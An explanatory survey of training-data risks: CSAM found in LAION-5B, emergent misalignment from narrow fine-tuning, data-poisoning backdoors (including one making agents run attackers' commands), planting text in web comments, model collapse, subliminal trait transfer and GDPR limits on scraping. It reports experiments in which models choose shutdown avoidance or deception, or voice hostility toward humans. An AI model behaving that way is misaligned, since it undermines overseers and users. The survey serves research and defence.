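Every new copy of a photograph of child abuse violates the child again, whatever a model learns from it. The nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of links and captions for more than five billion web images that was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION said it had "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating the LAION-5B dataset in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords, Fortune (2023) reported. Thiel's team used hashing, in which software reduces each image to a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. Hashing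 finds only images that child-protection groups have already identified. The team also checked only part of the dataset, so the true number is probably higher, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M, and the investigators reported the links to law enforcement. In 2024 LAION released a new version after checking the dataset's links against lists from child-protection groups. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that LAION had removed thousands of links. The new version does not change copies that people had already downloaded or the models trained on them.

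The suspected images made up less than a millionth of the dataset, and it is unclear how much they added to any model's abilities. Before the discovery, researchers believed that image generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, according to another Fortune (2023) article. Removing every abuse image would not prevent this unless the developer also removed either the pornography or the photographs of children.

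### Bad examples that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave hostile or malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some in which it said AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20 percent of answers to eight questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the better guide because the eight questions were hand-picked.

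When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model must therefore have picked up something from the context about why the assistant was writing the code. One explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model evidence about the character it is imitating, and a character who secretly sabotages code probably behaves badly elsewhere too. A rival explanation is that the parameter changes that produce bad code also happen to affect other behaviour.

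*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The experimenters found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and seemed to correspond to a persona. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model without fine-tuning raised them to as much as 45.4 percent. These results are good evidence for the first explanation in one model, but researchers still disagree about the cause, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

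Emergent misalignment has turned up in many models and does not require fine-tuning on code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7 percent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. This is about seven times the rate for GPT-4o, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how much more susceptible Llama is, because the rates depend on how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate for the same answers changed substantially with the judge or the cut-off. The rate also does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment is uneven across questions, so the rate also depends on which questions are chosen.

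A clean pretraining dataset offers little protection here, because a small fine-tuning set is enough to cause the change. An attacker could supply such a set deliberately, or a company could cause the change by accident by fine-tuning on a collection of bad advice.

### Text about misbehaving AI

If a model imitates characters from its training data, the web's many stories about rogue AI could teach it to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving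 badly for one model and well for the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or deceiving its developers. Some scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the machine-written documents described situations like them. Other scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent.

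| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent. The ordinary model scored close to that, and adding stories of bad behaviour brought its score to chance. The stories made no difference on the textbook scenarios. This is fairly weak evidence that such stories make models misbehave, although the filtered model's lower scores suggest that ordinary web text has some effect. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, and the textbook scores show that the model did not just repeat answers from matching documents.

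The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary model, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining.

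Good examples also worked when added only in the last 1 percent of base-model training. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when they were added throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model, though it lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

The models were small and answered two-option questions. Choosing the right action in such a question is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

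Filtering training data to change how a model behaves has had mixed results in other studies too. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several bad examples. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge.

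Tice and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for their results. The training data for their filtered model contained hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. They would still filter out some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use it to detect when it is being monitored.

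## Training data supplied by attackers or by other models

Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adding documents that made up about 1 percent of its training text. Outsiders can try the same thing, because developers copy most of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Language models also write a growing share of new web text, which developers often can't tell from human writing. A scraped dataset may therefore contain text written to sabotage the model and text that passes on the faults of earlier models.

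### Planting a backdoor

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The best-studied result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and then does something its developer never intended. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

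Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would protect large models, since 0.1 percent of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted documents taught the models a fairly harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger.

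The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100, no model reliably acquired the backdoor.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the planted share was

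420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035 percent

The table compares this with larger datasets. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need if the attack's success depended on their share of the dataset rather than their number. The last row is an extrapolation to the largest K2-Horizon model, because nobody has run the experiment at that size.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
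|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 15.1 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 315,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, adding more data doesn't dilute it. Collecting more of the web even helps the attacker a little, because it takes in more places where someone could have planted a document. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. It probably also matters that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text doesn't train the model to predict anything different after it.

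The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two smaller experiments. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

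The study does not show that 250 documents could do serious damage to a commercial model. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and the study did not put its poisoned models through realistic post-training. Writing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training.

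### Worse behaviour, and later training on clean data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean post-training data.

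The backdoor survived, but its success rate depended on the trigger and the size of the model. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. When the trigger was text that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts for the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, 51.9 percent for the middle-sized one and 13.1 percent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string in material the agent had to read, the highest success rate was 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of answers, and they did as well on ability tests as unpoisoned models.

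This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish study. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. The gibberish study's figure of 250 documents therefore does not carry over to this behaviour. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus size fixed, so they did not test whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough as the data grows.

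In a study of planted opinions, later training on clean data removed much of the effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

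The backdoor was more persistent in larger models, but the opinions were easier to remove from them. The two studies barely overlap in model size, so their results may not conflict. The behaviours also differ. The general questions and answers used in instruction tuning could weaken an opinion about aircraft makers, but they probably never include the trigger.

### How planted text gets through

An attacker's documents do nothing unless a crawler copies them and the developer's filters keep them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to text planted in public comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the text into copies of pages from Common Crawl. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters of an open training dataset. The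 chance for a randomly chosen page is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 percent

This is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that dataset. The estimate may be too high, because the researchers could not check which sites block automated comments.

Some people are already trying to interfere with training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines online communities that argue about AI. Some members run tools that trap AI crawlers in endless generated pages or give them text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026, only 14 of them from a service designed to poison training data. They also found one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, a public training dataset. These numbers are tiny, and the study did not test whether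 the pages affected any model.

Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of a sample of the service's code, yet 93.6 percent of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub code. The pipeline checks whether text looks like code, not whether the code works. Language models were poor substitutes for the human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, six models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

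### Defences against planted documents

Filtering has to be nearly perfect if a small number of planted documents is enough for an attack. A filter that catches 90 percent of 2,500 planted documents leaves 250. Developers can also check a document's provenance, meaning where it came from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or filtering them separately, flagging pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing each page with earlier copies to find new material.

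Provenance checks can exclude anonymous forum posts and comments, which contain much of the informal writing that makes web text varied. This loss probably does the most harm in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could more easily fill a large part of the text in such a language, and model developers have the least text to spare there.

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it. When Souly and colleagues did this, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also checking what an agent does. Developers can run it in an isolated environment, limit its permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger.

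Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This helps only if the defender can find the documents or the backdoor.

### Model collapse

Text from other models can damage a new model even if nobody intends it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models lose information about the real world when each one trains on the output of the last. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) sets out the procedure, in which developers train the first model on real data and each later model only on data generated by the one before it.

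Suppose the real data consists of 1,000 web pages, of which 2 are about a rare disease. The first model learns this share perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages. Each page has a 0.2 percent chance of being about the disease, so the chance that none of them is equals

0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5 percent

Usually there will be one, two or three pages about the disease. If there is only one, the next model learns that such pages make up 0.1 percent of the total, and the chance that it writes none rises to 37 percent. Once a model writes none, later models won't either, because they have no pages about the disease to learn from.

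| Generations of models | Chance that the disease has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 83% |

Chance alone causes this loss, and a larger sample nearly prevents it. With 100,000 pages, 200 of them about the disease, the topic would have almost no chance of vanishing within ten generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and studies how sample size affects it.

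Larger samples do not help if the models are biased against rare topics. Suppose each model writes about the disease a fifth less often than its training data does. The 200 pages become 160 after one generation, 128 after two, about 21 after ten and about 2 after twenty. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error. Samples are limited, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version the model could represent. These errors accumulate over the generations.

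In theory, the loss can go much further than one disease. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as a model giving all its probability to a single token. The people and subjects that appear least often would disappear first, long before that point, which would add to the fairness problems of under-represented groups.

### Keeping the real data

Few developers would throw away their original data after each model. In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the real data, but models of several sizes and designs avoided collapse when the output was added to the real data. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, adding the output keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

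The example of the rare disease shows why. If the original 1,000 pages stay in the dataset, the 2 pages about the disease are always there, so the topic cannot vanish. Each new batch also matters less. The first makes up a half of the collection, the next a third, and the one after that a quarter. The random error each batch adds, measured as a variance, shrinks with the square of that share. Compared with the variance from one full replacement, the total is

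1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.64

With replacement, each generation initially adds a full unit, so the share keeps drifting until the topic has disappeared or taken over.

Researchers disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one group that argues accumulation only delays it and another that found collapse even when real and generated data were mixed. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse, since a model's error can stay below a fixed limit and still be higher than with real data alone. The proportion of real data also matters. In the example, it falls to one page in eleven after ten generations, and a developer who can't afford to train on the whole collection has to take a sample, which might again leave out the disease.

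More than half of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens were generated by other models, and its developers still got working systems. They chose that data, however, whereas generated data is slowly accumulating on the web without any developer selecting it. To keep real data in their training sets, developers have to know which data is real, so old web archives have become more valuable and provenance checks are useful for more than security.

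### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the model the teacher was based on, using the remaining lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The effect also occurred when the data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

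van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and tried other preferences. In one case, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on data from an ordinary teacher. For one animal, they trained a classifier to tell the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a filter that examined individual lists would have found almost nothing to remove.

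*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers it writes. Because the student has nearly the same parameters, the easiest way for training to reproduce those numbers is to build in the same shift, and the student then loves owls too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports this account. It gave the teacher a bias by adding such a direction to its activity, and later found part of the same direction in the student.

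### When subliminal learning fails

If this explanation is right, the effect should mostly fail when teacher and student start from different models, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) did find only weak transfer between different base models. But sharing a base model isn't always enough. In the replication, the effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers with a preference for them.

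The method of fine-tuning also matters. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by freezing the model's parameters and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent without it.

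Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3 percent of the time when they trained all its parameters and 87 percent of the time when they used the smallest possible add-on. But they reject the word "artifact". Nief and colleagues had reported that the effect peaked at medium ranks, but Feng and colleagues found that it weakened as the rank rose once they tuned the size of the training steps for each rank. Other common ways of limiting a model's changes also strengthened the effect, as did more data. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more examples. Companies often use small add-ons to save money, so the conditions that favour the effect are common.

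Traits do not usually seem to grow stronger as they pass down a line of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested seven traits over several generations of models. The traits faded or held steady, except in a few runs where the trait strengthened and the model's writing got worse.

### Hidden traits as a form of poisoning

An attacker could use this kind of transfer deliberately. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests instead of writing numbers. The researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the preference, but models trained on the rest still acquired it, including models from other companies. None of the eleven defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the transfer, including telling a filtering model exactly how the attack worked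 and having another model rewrite every answer.

Filtering out this kind of poison may be possible, despite the claim that nobody can do it. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. One answer in the British dataset, for instance, listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. Such traces would also explain why the preference passed between unrelated models, which rarely happens when the training data consists of number lists.

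The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the backdoor study. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main experiments, every example came from the biased teacher. Someone who plants a few hundred web pages could not reach such proportions, but a company that sells fine-tuning data, or a model that writes it, could supply the whole set. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the finished model. Their own audits detected the preference only some of the time, and did worse when a password was needed to activate it.

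*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes examining the changes in a model's parameters instead of the data. If one teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, fine-tuning the same model on each changes its parameters differently, but the part of the change that carries the hidden trait is nearly the same every time. Comparing the changes can therefore isolate the trait even when no one knows what it is. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher, so a developer who has bought only one could not use it.

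## Legal limits on collecting personal data for training

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, covers most companies that train models on data about people in the EU. Developers therefore have less choice in how they handle personal data than in how carefully they check a dataset for planted documents or dangerous biology, which is mostly left to them. The regulation is based on the assumption that an organization knows whose data it holds and can delete it on request, but a company that has trained a model on billions of web pages usually can't identify those people or remove their data.

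The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has addressed the legal limits on collecting personal data for training in a December 2024 opinion on AI models and July 2026 draft guidelines on scraping. The consultation on the guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

In a hypothetical case, a gardener writes on a public forum that his neighbour, Marta Lind, has given up her allotment because her multiple sclerosis has got worse. A crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a language model on it. The post identifies Marta, so it contains personal data and the GDPR applies.

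### Who is responsible, and for what purpose

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. If a contractor scrapes pages on the developer's documented instructions, the developer is the controller. If two companies choose the collection criteria together, both are controllers, even if one does all the scraping and the other all the training. A developer that obtains a finished dataset is responsible for how it uses the data, and the original scraper generally isn't, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*. The law firm Sidley therefore suggests in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) that buyers investigate how the seller collected the data.

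The EDPB's draft leaves out organizations that scrape and hold datasets for others without training models themselves. That seems to describe Common Crawl, an archive many developers rely on, so the draft provides little guidance on its duties.

The controller also needs a specific purpose before collecting personal data. The gardener's purpose was to write to other gardeners, but a general-purpose model has no single use that its developer could name in advance. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the EDPB recommends that the developer instead describe its objective, such as whether the work is commercial or scientific and whether it serves the developer or someone else. Almost any company could do this in one sentence, and that sentence would tell Marta very little about where her illness might be mentioned.

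### Notice and data minimization

Under the GDPR, a controller that gets someone's data from a third party normally has to inform that person, but is excused if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants developers to justify the exception for each dataset, considering how many people it covers, how old it is and what safeguards they have adopted.

PPC Land describes two of the EDPB's examples. In the first, a developer collects twenty years of forum and social media text without direct identifiers, and probably does not have to contact anyone. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, including their names and email addresses, and does have to contact them.

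Developers who rely on the exception must still publish a notice giving the types of data, the legal basis and, as far as possible, the sources. Sidley adds that good practice may include a searchable list of the scraped web addresses. Marta could then find out that the developer had copied the forum, if she knew about the post and thought to look. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says in Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) that in practice no one reads these notices, although they are addressed to everyone.

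Data minimization means collecting only the personal data that the purpose requires. The EDPB does not treat this as a ban on large datasets. It suggests that developers define what data they want before they start, consider synthetic data, and skip sites that by their nature contain sensitive information. After collection, they can run software that removes phone numbers and social security numbers. None of these steps would reliably catch the gardener's post, because a gardening forum is not a sensitive site and the post contains no such numbers.

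### The legitimate-interest test

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The EDPB considers consent unworkable for scraping, because the scraper usually has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Publishing something on an open page is not consent, and neither is running a site without a robots.txt file. Private developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions.

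A developer's interest in processing personal data must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. The EDPB suggests that developers may have to narrow their collection criteria to avoid scraping "a wide part of the internet". But under the scaling laws, almost any extra text lowers a model's loss a little, so a developer can nearly always argue that a better model needed more data. The necessity condition therefore has little force unless regulators are willing to decide how good a model needs to be.

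Finally, people's interests and rights must not override the developer's interest. It counts in Marta's favour that the post concerns her health, that she did not publish it, and that she probably does not know a company copied it. The EDPB also warns that indiscriminate collection can make people censor themselves. The fact that the forum was open to everyone counts in the developer's favour.

Much then depends on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB thinks people can expect scraping if a site is freely accessible, permits scraping and tells its users that it might happen, but not if the site blocks crawlers and says that it does not allow AI training. It adds that publicity about generative AI may have made people more aware that companies reuse what they post. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the more companies scrape, the easier it becomes to say that everyone expected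 it. The test also helps little with Marta, whose expectations about her neighbour's posts are hard to guess.

If the balancing test goes against the developer, extra safeguards can change the result, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Examples include excluding sensitive sources by default, letting people opt out and limiting memorization. In the EDPB's worked examples, a company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without such safeguards fails the test. The developer of a text model passes if, among other things, it uses only freely accessible sources where people clearly made the content public, excludes copyrighted material and guards against memorization.

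Squire Patton Boggs objects that data protection authorities are poorly placed to decide whether a scraper infringed copyright, which is normally a matter for the civil courts. It also argues that output filters should not count as reducing the intrusion, because the data stays in the parameters and the filter only hides it. The second objection is persuasive for filters, but it does not apply to deduplication or differential privacy, which reduce what the model stores.

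### Health data collected by accident

Passing the legitimate-interest test does not by itself allow the developer to use Marta's diagnosis, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other subjects, known as special categories, unless a specific exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers information that the person has manifestly made public, and it might have applied if Marta had written the post herself. Her neighbour wrote it, so neither exception applies.

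A strict reading would make nearly all large-scale scraping illegal, since any big crawl contains posts like this one. To avoid that result, the EDPB turned to a judgment from 2019, *GC and Others*, in which people wanted Google to remove search results that revealed sensitive facts about them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that similar reasoning can cover sensitive data that a scraper picks up unintentionally. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists four conditions:

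1. The processing resembles that of a search engine.
2. The developer did not collect the sensitive data on purpose.
3. It was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the crawl would capture such data.
4. The developer takes measures to prevent its spread.

Those measures range from filters before collection to monitoring the model's answers after release. The third condition could become harder to meet because language models can identify the gardener's sentence as health information and are getting cheaper to run over a whole crawl.

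Squire Patton Boggs considers the comparison with search engines weak. Google can verifiably remove a result for one person on request, which is partly why the court allowed search engines some flexibility. A developer can delete the gardener's post from its dataset but has no equally dependable way to remove it from a trained model. The EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". This is the most serious weakness in the draft, because the exception covers the most sensitive data and depends on a remedy that developers can't offer.

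### Objection and erasure

Marta can object to the use of her data for reasons related to her own situation, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She can also demand that the developer erase her data. CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that these rights cover both training datasets and models that are not anonymous.

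The developer can search its dataset for "Marta Lind", which will find the gardener's post and posts about anyone else with that name, but miss those that call her "Marta from plot 12". Retraining the current model would be expensive and unlearning would be unreliable, so in practice she could probably expect a cleaner dataset for the next model and an output filter on the current one.

### When a model counts as anonymous

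The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer who operates an anonymous model has no obligations under it to the people whose data was used in training. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. The developer must show that personal data about people in the training set is insignificantly likely to be extracted directly from the model or obtained through queries, even by accident, considering all the means that someone might reasonably use.

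The EDPB set no number for "insignificant", and a clean test result proves less than it may appear to. Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 attempts to extract personal data and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 0.03 percent chance of success, the auditor would still fail every time with probability

0.9997^10,000 ≈ 5 percent

The auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the leak rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar user requests would produce about 300 leaks.

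Some models would clearly fail the EDPB's test for anonymity, such as the Pythia model that returned a fifth of the email addresses in Maricato's experiment. VaultGemma is more likely to pass, at least for people whose details appeared in only one training sequence.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether that use is also unlawful. If another company deploys it, that company should first check how the developer got the data and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the EDPB thinks the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use, though the developer could still face a penalty for the training. Regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully used data and,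 in serious cases, the model.

Some lawyers and regulators deny that a model can contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model stores only fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them. On this view, people have rights over the dataset and over what a chatbot says about them, but not over the model's parameters. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a related argument in *LLMs Are Not Databases*.

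The argument is right about most people in the data. The model may have learned from the gardener's post only that some illnesses make gardening harder, and Luo and colleagues recovered hardly any contact details when they asked their models directly. But how a model stores information should not settle the question. A compressed file does not look like the document inside it either, and if a prompt reliably produces someone's phone number, it matters little to that person that the model stores it as parameters. A Munich court took a similar view in a November 2025 copyright case, ruling that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics.

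The European Data Protection Board's test for whether a model is anonymous is a reasonable middle position, but it classifies the model as a whole. A regulator could decide that a model is not anonymous because it reveals a few thousand email addresses, even if nobody could recover a particular person's diagnosis from it.

### Court rulings and fines

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, noting that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

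The court also applied the search-engine reasoning, more than a year before the EDPB proposed doing so. Where a post revealed sensitive facts about someone other than its author, the court held that the prohibition took effect only when that person asked for removal. Under this approach, Marta would have to find the post and ask for its removal before the prohibition protected her. The court examined the case only provisionally because the proceedings were urgent. Meta could notify its own users and offer them an objection form, which a company scraping an unrelated forum can't do.

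Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, partly for training on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. It also faulted OpenAI for poorly informing users, inadequate age checks and failing to report a data breach. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

### Commitments from developers

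British and Irish regulators have recently relied more on negotiation. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2025 its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) chose eleven model developers to supervise, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their market share and their use of risky training data. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ten are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

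The promises include clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are mainly changes to documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple will describe its training purposes and exclusion filters in more detail. Neither example shows that a company collected less data.

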